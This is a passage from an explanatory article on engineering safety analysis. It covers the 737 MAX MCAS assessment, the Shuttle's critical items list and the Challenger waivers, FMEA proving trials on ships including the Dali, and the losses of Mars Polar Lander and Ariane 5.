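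Boeing had some grounds for its assumption, which was consistent with the FAA's guidance at the time and which Boeing used for flight controls on all its models. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same false reading and landed safely after switching off the stabiliser motor. But even that captain switched the motor back on once, and the problem returned, before he switched it off for good. The NTSB concluded that the pilots on all three flights had responded differently, and that none had responded as Boeing assumed.

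Other investigations examined why the regulator had not caught the mistake. The FAA set up a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which included the FAA itself, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities (Bellamy, 2019). The panel submitted its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification plans properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Boeing had also not adequately briefed the regulators, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

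The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* was harsher, with sections on "Fragmented Oversight of MCAS" and "A Plan to Downplay MCAS", and another on Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light. A better-informed regulator might have questioned the "major" classification, but its engineers would still have needed a reason to doubt that pilots would respond as expected, and the simulator test had given them none.

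### What changed after the accidents

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. According to Aerospace America, it wanted manufacturers to test how pilots respond to a failure together with every alert and indication that could accompany it. Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. In response to Section 115 of the Act, the FAA emphasised in its guidance that manufacturers should clearly document technical details, failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

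Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer whose safety case depends on the crew should verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time. Pilots and human factors specialists should take part in these checks. The manufacturer should also consider what happens if the crew respond late, wrongly or not at all. If a delay would have severe effects, the failure may need its own warning, or the designers may have to change the system.

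These checks address the mistake in the MCAS assessment much more directly than the new text of section 25.1309 does. The new conditions on latent failures came from a working group that reported in 2010, eight years before the first accident, and they would not have helped, because the false sensor readings were not hidden. The explicit ban on single failures would not have helped either, because it still applies only to catastrophic failure conditions. A manufacturer that classed the same fault as major could use one sensor.

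The guidance also leaves room for judgement. Simulator tests "may" be necessary in complex situations, but if the manufacturer considers the warnings recognisable and the workload reasonable, it can still assume in its analysis that the crew will respond correctly.

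## The list of risks that stay in the design: spacecraft

Spacecraft designers cannot back up every part whose failure would be catastrophic. A second heat shield or set of landing gear could add so much weight that the spacecraft could not carry a payload. Designers therefore accept some parts whose failure alone can destroy the vehicle, and try to make those failures extremely unlikely. They record each part on a *critical items list*, with written reasons for accepting the risk.

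Investigators examined the Space Shuttle's list closely after the loss of Challenger on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had put the joint on the list in 1980. Their revised entry of December 1982 listed the effect of a leak as loss of the vehicle and crew, and NASA had decided to fly with that risk.

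### NASA's rule and its waivers

From 1977, NASA required nearly every Shuttle system to be *fail-safe*, meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after a failure in that system. Engineers also had to be able to check the backups between flights and, as far as possible, during them. The rule exempted the main structure, the heat protection and the pressure vessels, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident.

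Engineers gave each item a criticality category:

| Category | Worst effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle if the item fails |
| 1R | Loss of life or vehicle if the item and its backups all fail |
| 2 | Loss of the mission if the item fails |
| 2R | Loss of the mission if the item and its backups all fail |
| 3 | Anything less serious |

The R in NASA's categories stands for redundancy. The military's severity categories recorded only how bad the outcome could be, whereas NASA's also recorded whether a backup could prevent it. According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), items in the top four categories made up the critical items list. Some items with backups were on the list because the crew could not easily tell in flight whether the backup still worked.

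If designers could not make an item meet the fail-safe rule, they had to ask NASA's managers for a *waiver*, a signed permission to fly with it. The request included a *retention rationale*, the case for keeping the item as it was. In 1982, the rationale for the struts that absorb the shock of landing had four parts:

- **Design:** Even under the worst loads, a strut could survive one landing at 94 tonnes, descending at 2.9 metres per second, without bending permanently.
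- **Test:** Engineers simulated the loads of a strut's whole life, with a safety factor of 4, and tested its strength separately.
- **Inspection:** The manufacturer checked the materials and coatings, and ground crews looked for damage between flights.
- **Failure history:** A nut broke when engineers dropped the landing gear in tests, so the designers changed it to a steel one.

These are good reasons to expect a strut to hold, but they don't include a probability of failure, so a manager could not tell from the entry whether the struts were more dangerous than the thousands of other items on the list.

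Waiver requests passed through three levels of management. Level III was the project office at the NASA centre responsible for the hardware, Level II ran the Shuttle programme from Houston, and Level I was NASA headquarters. For the boosters, the responsible centre was the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol.

### The backup that could not be relied on

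Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. Crews at the launch site connected the cases at *field joints*, where the rim of one case fitted into a slot in the next. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Thiokol based the joint on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had one O-ring in each joint, and added the second as a backup.

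Thiokol expected the pressure of the burning fuel to squeeze the joint shut. In 1977 its engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times that pressure, but the joint opened by as much as 1.3 mm. If the gap became wide enough, the second O-ring would no longer press against the metal.

Thiokol did not think this would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent up the management chain in 1978 and 1979. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo.

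NASA classified the joint as 1R in November 1980. Yet according to the entry, the second O-ring lost its compression once the pressure reached about 40% of its maximum, and nobody knew whether it would seal if the first one failed. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the Shuttle programme, said he would classify an item with that description as Criticality 1.

After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that the second O-ring was not a dependable backup, and on 17 December they changed the joint's classification to Criticality 1.

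### The case for keeping the joint

Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the rationale for flying with one working seal. He pointed out that none of the 18 motors fired so far had failed, counting three qualification motors, five development motors and ten that had flown. He also cited successful tests of 1,076 joints on the Titan.

Eighteen motors are a small sample for a failure that has to be extremely rare. If each motor had a 5% chance of failing, all 18 would still succeed about 40% of the time, and a Shuttle with two such motors would be lost on about one flight in ten.

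The Titan sample was much larger, but the joints were different. Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep much of the pressure off the O-ring, while Thiokol's O-rings had to withstand most of it. The National Research Council noted that the rationale left out this difference and the O-ring damage that engineers had already seen on Titan and on the Shuttle's second flight. The rationale also left out an O-ring that had failed in a pressure test. Nobody updated the document after 1982, so none of the later damage appeared in it.

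The joint now broke the fail-safe rule and needed a waiver. Glynn Lunney, then the Shuttle programme manager, approved the new category after a telephone call with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project. According to the Presidential Commission, he did so without convening the board that controlled the programme's requirements. Michael Weeks, at headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the Shuttle's sixth flight. Two other NASA officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this and remembered the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

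Lunney and several managers at Marshall believed that the second O-ring would work in most joints and fail only where small manufacturing errors added up to a loose fit. They may have had reasonable grounds for this in 1983. But nobody wrote the belief into the list or the waiver, where Ray and other doubters could have challenged it. Most problem reports also kept the old 1R label, which the Presidential Commission found still in use at Marshall five weeks after the accident. A manager who read only those reports would have thought the joint had a backup.

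### How damage became acceptable

Thiokol and NASA had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 1.35 mm into one of them. After the tenth flight, in February 1984, engineers found damage in two more joints.

Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 2.29 mm of an O-ring. In a laboratory test, one still sealed with 2.41 mm missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying. In effect, the requirement changed from no damage to less damage than the calculated maximum.

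Part of the damage probably came from the test for leaks in the joint. Technicians pumped air between the two O-rings, but at low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from about 3.4 bar to 14 bar. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes directed jets of hot gas at the O-rings. The Presidential Commission's table of flights lists heat damage to field joints on one of the first nine flights and on six of the 15 that followed the change to 14 bar. (The Commission's text puts the later share at more than half.) Mulloy and a Thiokol manager both testified that they knew the test could make holes.

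A flight in April 1985 proved the calculation wrong. The first O-ring in a *nozzle joint*, where the exhaust nozzle meets the case, never sealed. It lost 4.3 mm and the second O-ring lost 0.8 mm, though engineers had predicted two months earlier that they would lose at most 1.8 mm and 0.1 mm. Mulloy then imposed a *launch constraint*, which NASA reserved for problems serious enough to stop a launch, but he waived it for flight after flight. Marshall did not tell headquarters that the constraint existed.

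Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put the same constraint on the field joints, since the analysis behind them now looked doubtful too. Mulloy replied that the leak test on that nozzle joint had been too weak to reveal a bad O-ring, while the field joints already had the stronger test. His answer explained how a faulty ring had passed inspection, but it did not address the risk that an O-ring that was sound when tested would fail to seal at ignition, in a joint without a dependable backup.

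Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president of this in July 1985. He wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it was "a jump ball" whether the joint would hold. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that the lack of a good second seal in the field joint was the most critical problem, but that it was safe to continue flying.

### The coldest launch

In January 1985, the Shuttle took off with its booster joints at 12 °C, the coldest launch until then, and gas blew past the first O-ring in a field joint on each booster. Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart to see how fast the rubber sprang back. At 38 °C the rubber stayed in contact with the metal, at 24 °C it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 10 °C it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real joint, the second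 O-ring was unlikely to seal later than about a third of a second after ignition.

The forecast for Challenger's launch was far colder, and the joints were expected to be at about −1 °C. The night before, Thiokol's engineers warned against launching. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts that Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. According to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 12 °C, or that its engineers still objected.

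During the discussion that night, the managers compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights had taken place at anything from 12 to 24 °C, with no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged field joints |
|---|---|---|
| 17 °C or below | 4 | 4 |
| 19 °C or above | 20 | 3 |

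If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The comparison is complicated by the stronger leak test, because all four cold flights came after it was introduced. But among the 15 flights that had the stronger test, all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warm ones had damage, and the probability of that happening by chance was about 1 in 90. Anyone with the flight records could have done this calculation before the launch. The retention rationale should have contained the evidence for keeping the joint, but it did not cover temperature.

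### The 1988 review

After the accident, NASA ordered its contractors to redo the FMEA for the whole Shuttle, and hired other contractors to check the results independently. The number of items in categories 1 and 1R rose from 2,369 to an estimated 4,686 by November 1987. The count rose because NASA had told analysts to list individual components, even identical ones, and to include pressure vessels, not because the Shuttle had become more dangerous. For the main engines' pumps and turbines, for example, it went from 8 to 67.

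The National Research Council thought the longer list could make the Shuttle less safe. NASA's instructions treated every Criticality 1 and 1R item alike, so senior managers would have to divide their attention among thousands of items, many of which were very unlikely to fail. The Council contrasted this with nuclear power, where analysts could find several million sequences of failures that could lead to a core meltdown, but five to ten of them typically made up 90% of the risk.

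The Council also pointed out that parts of the Orbiter, the winged vehicle that carries the crew, had suffered 56 Criticality 1 failures in flight before the accident, none of which caused the predicted disaster. The chance that a failure leads to the worst outcome, β in the military's formula, was evidently well below 1 for many items. It was probably no more than about 5% on average, since a higher value would have made 56 harmless failures in a row unlikely. This supports ranking the items, but the damaged O-rings had also been harmless on every flight before Challenger's last. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next attempt look safer.

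The Council criticized the retention rationales most harshly. It considered them biased towards proving that a design was safe, and saw little effort to find ways to remove the failure modes. The engineers responsible for a design usually wrote its rationale, and the Council found no detailed independent assessment of the rationales. It also found no formal criteria for approving or rejecting a waiver.

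The FMEA also had little influence on the repairs. NASA required 159 changes before the next flight, but before the new analyses were ready, managers chose most of the early changes from lists by engineers, astronauts and others. The military had long complained about late analyses too, although NASA had good reason not to wait for them after a fatal accident.

The Council recommended that NASA have someone independent evaluate each rationale, set objective criteria for waivers and rank the most critical items by probability. It also wanted NASA to adopt *probabilistic risk assessment* as soon as possible. In this method, analysts combine fault trees with test and flight data to estimate how likely each kind of accident is. The Council added that such estimates should not replace good engineering. NASA initially did less than the Council recommended, adopting a ranking based mostly on judgement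 and asking each project manager to name the 20 riskiest items.

### NASA's reluctance to use numbers

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA had assessed the Shuttle as a whole without numerical estimates and had calculated risks only for particular subsystems. According to a popular story, this practice began during Apollo, when a contractor calculated that astronauts had less than a 5% chance of landing on the Moon and returning safely. NASA's leaders, alarmed by the possible public reaction, then supposedly gave up such estimates and relied on FMEA instead.

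The story is hard to verify and probably oversimplified. NASA's 1966 procedure for Apollo was an FMECA, which ranks failures by probability as well as severity, so NASA had not abandoned numbers altogether. If the estimate was as low as people say, it was also badly wrong, because Apollo crews landed on six of their seven attempts and all seven crews came home. In that case, NASA would have had a fair reason to distrust later estimates of this kind.

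But without calculated figures, people at NASA disagreed widely about the Shuttle's risk. In an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could expect to lose one Shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches. It eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

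NASA granted waivers one item at a time, which may help explain the managers' optimism. Suppose the 4,686 most critical items contributed equally to a 1% chance of losing the Shuttle on each flight. Any one item would then cause a loss about once in 470,000 flights. A manager could sign a waiver for each item in good conscience without ever seeing the combined 1% risk. Aviation regulators had faced the same problem with Concorde. They had set a risk limit for the whole aircraft, then divided it among the separate failure conditions.

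An estimate of the probability that the joint would fail might not have grounded the Shuttle in 1982, because an analyst who trusted the Titan record could have calculated a very low figure. But the analyst would have had to revise that figure after each case of O-ring damage, and to count the flights without damage as well as those with it.

NASA has since adopted probabilistic risk assessment, but it has kept the principle behind the old rule. Its *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017) require a crewed spacecraft to survive at least one failure without a catastrophe, with exceptions for parts such as the main structure and the walls of pressure vessels. European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), including one on FMEA (2009) and one on the control of critical items (2008).

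## Proving the analysis by causing failures: ships

On some offshore vessels, engineers check the FMEA with *proving trials*, in which they deliberately cause failures. For example, a crew can take a vessel into open water, cut half its electrical power and see whether it stays in place. This kind of test is easier on a ship than on a spacecraft. NASA could not make a booster joint leak during a launch to see whether the second O-ring would hold.

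### Which ships need an FMEA

Most ships sail without a whole-ship FMEA. Their designers follow detailed rules from a *classification society*, a non-governmental organisation that writes engineering standards for ships and inspects ships against them. *Procedures for Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, an annex to the international safety code for high-speed craft, says this works for traditional vessels because long experience had produced rules with a level of risk that people accepted without defining it. Builders of large high-speed craft, such as fast ferries, had little such experience, so the annex proposes an analysis of failures instead. The current code, the *International Code of Safety for High-Speed Craft, 2000* (2000), comes from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, and is mandatory for high-speed craft built since 1 July 2002.

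The other main group is *dynamically positioned* (DP) vessels. A ship that drills a well or lays pipe often has to stay in one place without anchors. Its computers compare its position with where it should be, and drive thrusters that push against the wind, waves and current. IMO's *Guidelines for vessels and units with dynamic positioning (DP) systems* (2017), which engineers cite as MSC.1/Circ.1580, define three equipment classes by what a single fault can do:

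| Class | After a single fault | Faults that count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vessel may lose position | – |
| 2 | The vessel keeps its position | Any active component, such as a generator, thruster, switchboard or remote-controlled valve, and some cables and pipes |
| 3 | The vessel keeps its position | Any component, and the loss of everything in one compartment to fire or flooding |

IMO asks for an FMEA and proving trials for classes 2 and 3, but not for class 1. For the two higher classes, it also counts a single careless act by an operator as a fault if the act is reasonably probable. The guidelines are recommendations, but national authorities certify vessels against them, either directly or through classification societies. The owner and the customer normally agree which class a job needs, based on what would happen if the vessel moved out of position.

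### How much thrust has to survive

Suppose a class 2 construction vessel has six thrusters of 300 kilonewtons (kN) each. The port switchboard powers three and the starboard switchboard powers the other three. The designers decide that no single failure may stop more than one switchboard and its three thrusters, so at least 900 kN of the vessel's 1,800 kN must remain after the worst single failure. IMO calls this minimum capability the *worst-case failure design intent*.

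The analyst then uses the FMEA to find the *worst-case failure*, the single fault that would do the most damage. If that fault would leave less than 900 kN, the design does not meet its intent.

The crew can therefore rely on only half the vessel's thrust, even when everything works. If the wind and current push with a force of 1,000 kN, six thrusters can hold the vessel in place using 56% of their capacity, but three cannot hold it even at full capacity. IMO recommends that class 2 and 3 vessels stop work in such conditions. It also wants the control computers to run a *consequence analysis*, which continuously calculates whether the vessel would stay in place after the worst-case failure and sounds an alarm if it would not.

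Crews do not always stop in time. *DP Event Bulletin 02-24* (2024), from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), describes a supply vessel transferring cargo beside a pipelaying vessel, whose thrusters drove a strong wash against it. Ten minutes after the transfer began, the supply vessel's master warned that his thrusters were at 77% of capacity. Fifteen minutes later one thruster failed, and the wash forced the vessel off position. The supply vessel's FMEA may have been correct in every row, because a class 2 vessel can hold position after a failure only if the crew keep enough thrust in reserve.

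### A trial from start to finish

On the construction vessel, the analyst predicts that losing the port switchboard will stop three thrusters and leave the other three holding the vessel in position. The test engineers turn this row of the FMEA into a written test. They specify the starting conditions, how they will cause the failure, and everything they expect to see. For example, they might expect thrusters 1, 3 and 5 to stop, both control computers to keep running, and the vessel to stay within three metres of where it started.

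They then take the vessel to open water and set up its power system as the crew will use it at work. The crew can connect the two switchboards through a breaker called a *bus tie*. With the bus tie closed, the generators share the load, but a short circuit on one side can black out both sides if the breaker opens too slowly, so a trial with the bus tie open gives little evidence of how the vessel will behave with it closed.

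Next, the engineers cut the power to the port switchboard and record what happens. Suppose four thrusters stop instead of three, and the engineers find that the fourth thruster's cooling pump is connected to the wrong switchboard. An analyst working from the drawings would probably have missed this, because the drawings show the correct connection.

The vessel has 600 kN left instead of the 900 kN the designers intended. The owner can move the pump's cable to the starboard switchboard and repeat the test, or correct the FMEA to make 600 kN the new limit, which means stopping work in lighter winds than planned. If the thrusters behave as predicted and only an alarm differs from the description, correcting the FMEA may be enough.

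Trials can also reveal latent failures, such as a worn-out backup battery. IMO calls for the control computers' batteries to last at least 30 minutes after the main supply fails. Engineers can check this by cutting that supply and timing how long the computers keep running.

But engineers can test only the failures they have thought of, and often only a mild version of them. Opening a breaker just removes the power, whereas a short circuit can first disturb the voltage across the whole system. On a class 3 vessel, engineers can switch off everything in a compartment to imitate a fire, but they don't start a real one. In calm weather, they can find out which thrusters survive a failure, but they have to calculate whether those thrusters would hold the vessel in position in a gale.

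### Repeating the trials

IMO recommends a complete set of tests when a vessel enters service and again at least every five years. In between, the owner should test all important systems every year, within three months of the anniversary, and confirm that the FMEA is still valid. The owner should also arrange a new survey, with any necessary tests, after the correction of a defect, a significant repair or alteration, or an accident that affects the vessel's safety.

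IMCA has published guidance on marine FMEA since 2002. The latest version, *Code of practice on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)* (2024), covers the analysis and the proving trials, and includes a checklist. Some owners were testing a fixed percentage of the trials programme each year to finish it in five years, which IMCA says does not comply with its guidelines or IMO's. On that schedule, a backup that breaks just after its test could stay broken for almost five years.

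Owners do not have to repeat every test each year, though. According to Hydro International's *DP Trials Programmes for DP Vessels Guidance*, IMCA helps them identify items they can test less often or show to be reliable in another way.

### Why vessels lose position

IMCA also collects reports of DP failures and near misses. It received 177 reports from 133 vessels for 2023, according to IMCA's *Event analysis reveals common causes of DP failure* (2024). For part of 2025, IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) lists 227 events. In 67 of them, or about 30%, the vessel lost its position or heading. IMCA classifies each event by its main cause, which describes the overall effect, and by a secondary cause, which is the trigger:

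| Category | Main cause | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusters and propulsion | 60 | 8 |
| Power | 44 | 14 |
| Computers | 33 | 23 |
| Position references | 30 | 5 |
| Electrical | 16 | 45 |
| Human | 12 | 35 |
| Sensors | 9 | 7 |
| Environment | 8 | 13 |
| External factors | 6 | 12 |
| Mechanical | 4 | 28 |

Thrusters are the most common main cause but one of the rarest triggers. This suggests that when a thruster stops, the problem often began with something else, such as a cable fault or a person's mistake. An analyst who lists only "thruster stops" has probably recorded the effect of another failure.

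The table includes events in which the vessel stayed in place, so it does not directly rank the causes of lost position. Of the actual losses of position from 2000 to 2016, Olubitan, Loughney and colleagues attributed 20.6% to thrusters and another 20.6% to position reference systems, the instruments that tell the computers where the vessel is. *The Use of Simulators for the Emergency Response Training* (2025) attributes over half of incidents on DP vessels to thrusters and computers together. Thrusters are prominent in all three sets of figures, but the other causes vary with the period and with what the researchers count.

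IMCA's published totals do not separate the failures that an FMEA had predicted from those it had missed. One case from IMCA (2020) shows how an analyst could miss a failure. To rotate a vessel near a wind farm, an operator switched off automatic control of its heading but not of its position, not realising that the computers would still try to hold it at a fixed point. As the vessel turned side-on to the current, its thrusters worked harder, until the starboard power system failed and the vessel lost half its thrust. It then lost position completely, and the master had to steer it away by hand.

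An analyst who starts with "starboard power system fails" would predict that the other half of the thrusters could hold the vessel, missing the load that the operator's choice had already added to them. To catch the problem, the analyst would need a row for selecting the wrong control mode, and the engineers would need to test that mistake in a current.

The US Coast Guard has advised operators of DP vessels to keep their switchboards separate, so that a failure nobody foresaw can black out only one of them. The switchboards were separate in 192 of the 227 events in IMCA's 2025 figures. Most vessels may have been working that way, so this does not mean that separation is dangerous.

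### The Dali

The container ship Dali was not required to have propulsion that could withstand any single failure. It was leaving Baltimore at 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024 when its low-voltage electrical system failed. About four minutes later, it struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers.

The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the first blackout to one loose wire. The ship's generators produced electricity at 6,600 volts, and a transformer lowered the voltage for the lights, the steering pumps and the pumps that cooled the main engine. A breaker between the generators and the transformer stayed closed only while a small control wire carried current. When the shipyard built the switchboard, this wire's label covered too much of its metal tip, so the tip did not fit fully into its connector.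 When the connection failed, the breaker opened. No alarm warned the crew beforehand, because the failure had the same effect on the circuit as someone deliberately opening the breaker.

Eight seconds later, the main engine shut down automatically because its cooling pump had lost power. An electrician restored the low-voltage supply by hand after 58 seconds, but the engine stayed off. About a minute after that, the two running generators ran short of fuel and the ship blacked out again.

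The pump supplying fuel to those generators had stopped in the first blackout and could not restart by itself. It was a *flushing pump*, meant for cleaning out fuel pipes during maintenance. The ship had proper fuel pumps, which came in pairs and restarted automatically, but the crew had used the flushing pump instead for at least seven months. Switching back would have meant spending several days cleaning the pipes.

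A tested single-failure analysis could have caught the consequences of both problems with two rows:

| Failure mode | Effect to predict | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer breaker opens without a command | Steering and cooling pumps stop, then the main engine | Open the breaker in open water, with the engine running |
| Generators' fuel pump does not restart after a blackout | Both running generators lose fuel and the ship blacks out again | Cut and restore the low-voltage supply, then watch the fuel pressure for at least ten minutes |

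The analyst would not have needed to know about the wire to fill in the first row. The ship had thousands of similar connections, but the breaker opening has the same effect whichever connection fails. The analyst would have noted that a second transformer could take over in about ten seconds, but only if the crew had set the breakers to automatic. On the Dali they were set to manual, and neither the ship's operator nor its classification society had a rule about the setting.

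Automatic changeover would still have been too slow to keep the engine running, because it stopped after eight seconds. The crew could cancel the shutdown, but they had only six seconds to press the button, in the dark and with many alarms sounding, which the NTSB thought unrealistic to expect. The owner would therefore have had to reconfigure the engine so that low cooling-water pressure did not stop it. The NTSB says this change can be made at any time.

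Investigators eventually ran this test themselves. The low-voltage supply failed twice more in April 2024 before engineers found the loose wire. The investigators then pulled the wire out, and the breaker opened immediately. With the breakers set to automatic, the second transformer took over after about ten seconds.

The same test before the accident would have shown what happens when the breaker opens, but it would not necessarily have found the loose wire. The crew had started using that transformer only the day before, after at least seven months without it. The wire also made contact intermittently, so the transformer could have passed a short test. The NTSB thought an infrared inspection might have found the wire, because a poor connection heats up.

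Finding the problem in the second row would have required analyzing the ship as the crew actually ran it. An analyst working from the drawings would have seen paired fuel pumps that restarted automatically, and would have had no reason to worry. Synergy, the ship's operator, was in contact with the crew every day and inspected the ship twice a year. The NTSB found that Synergy's managers did not know the flushing pump was supplying the generators, although one of them had been copied on an email in January 2024 saying that the proper pumps were out of use.

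The crew had seen this failure the day before the accident. While the ship was in port, a crew member accidentally blocked a generator's exhaust and caused a blackout. Another generator started, ran for about five minutes and then failed because nobody had restarted the flushing pump. The crew restarted the pump and continued preparing to leave. Engineers who ended a trial as soon as the other generator restored power would have recorded a success. In a proper trial, they would have compared the second blackout with their prediction and changed the fuel supply before the ship sailed.

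Even with both problems fixed, the Dali could not have met the class 2 standard, because it had only one main engine and one propeller. The NTSB recommended that the Coast Guard study how large single-engine cargo ships could keep their propulsion and steering in confined waters. A tug could provide some backup in the meantime. Two tugs had helped the Dali away from its berth, but they left about 17 minutes before the blackout, as was normal in Baltimore. An analyst who had listed "main engine stops near the bridge" would have had good reason to keep one of them, an escort tug, with the ship.

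## Accidents in which no part breaks

FMEA suits accidents that start when a part fails, such as the Dali's blackout, which began with a loose wire. In the late 1990s, Europe lost a rocket whose components were working as designed, and NASA probably lost a Mars lander the same way.

### A signal mistaken for a landing

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, had saved money by not having the lander transmit during its descent, so investigators had no record of the last minutes. They could not rule out other causes, but JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses "little doubt" about the probable one, which is that the software shut down the landing engines when the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground.

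The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor, and the first leg to touch the ground would trigger the shutdown. But the sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up. JPL describes how the software handled the signals:

1. It read each sensor 100 times a second. If two readings in a row indicated touchdown, it stored the value "true" for that leg. No later reading could change the value back.
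2. At 40 metres, it checked for broken sensors. If a sensor was still indicating touchdown, the software ignored that leg from then on.
3. It then shut down the engines if the stored value was "true" for any leg with a good sensor.

The check in step 2 worked. When engineers tested the software with a sensor stuck on, it correctly ignored that sensor. However, the sensors that gave a false signal as the legs unfolded were not broken. They passed the check about a minute later because they were reading correctly again, but the stored value was still "true". With its engines off, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (80 kilometres an hour).

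A false signal could cause a premature shutdown only if it covered two consecutive readings, which were 10 milliseconds apart. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two, one shorter than 10 never did, and for lengths in between it depended on when the signal began. A 12-millisecond signal had a one in five chance of covering two readings, so if all three legs gave signals of that length at unrelated moments, the chance of a premature shutdown was 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander in a cold vacuum chamber, and each time one leg gave a signal of at least 25 milliseconds, which would have caused a crash in a real landing.

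The engineers had several chances to catch the error. The system requirements prohibited using the sensor data until just above the surface but did not explain why, and the software requirements left the rule out. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signal. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the real software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

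They found the error by accident after the loss. An engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down. The fix was one line of code that reset the stored value.

The touchdown software met its own written requirements but violated a system requirement, so an analyst who had only the software requirements would not have counted its behavior as a failure.

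### Two healthy units with the same program

The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two *inertial reference systems*, units that measure its movement and orientation. One was active and the other ran as a backup. The main computer would switch to the backup if it detected that the active unit had failed.

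An FMEA row for "inertial unit stops" would therefore have listed a mild effect. Suppose that random faults stop a unit once in 10,000 hours, and that a launch takes half an hour. Each unit then has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of stopping during the launch, and if the faults are independent, the chance of losing both is

(5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

But the two units had identical software and underwent the same acceleration. Both tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767, and the number was too large. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped less than a tenth of a second later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

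Both units had done what their specification required, which was to report any program error of this kind, save the details and shut down the processor. That is sensible when a random hardware fault has corrupted one unit, because the backup is probably healthy. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, and pointed out that two healthy units had been shut down. The Board recommended that such equipment never stop sending its best estimate.

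The calculation that stopped the units was meant to align them before lift-off and had no use in flight. On the earlier Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that crews could restart a late countdown quickly, a feature they had used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but engineers were reluctant to change software that worked.

The engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables that could grow too large. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% and partly because they reasoned that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, but the partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the specification. A ground test with simulated flight signals would have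 exposed the problem, but nobody ran one, and the full flight simulations used software models instead of the real units.

*The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the loss of the rocket as a case study in system engineering. That description is fair, because the same software had flown successfully on Ariane 4 and became dangerous when engineers moved it to the faster Ariane 5.

### Leveson's argument

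Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a theory of safety around accidents like these in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She argues that engineers often confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, which engineers can measure on a test bench. Safety depends on how the part interacts with other parts, with its operators and with its surroundings. A valve can work perfectly and still release gas into a room where someone is welding, so nobody can tell whether it is safe by examining only the valve.

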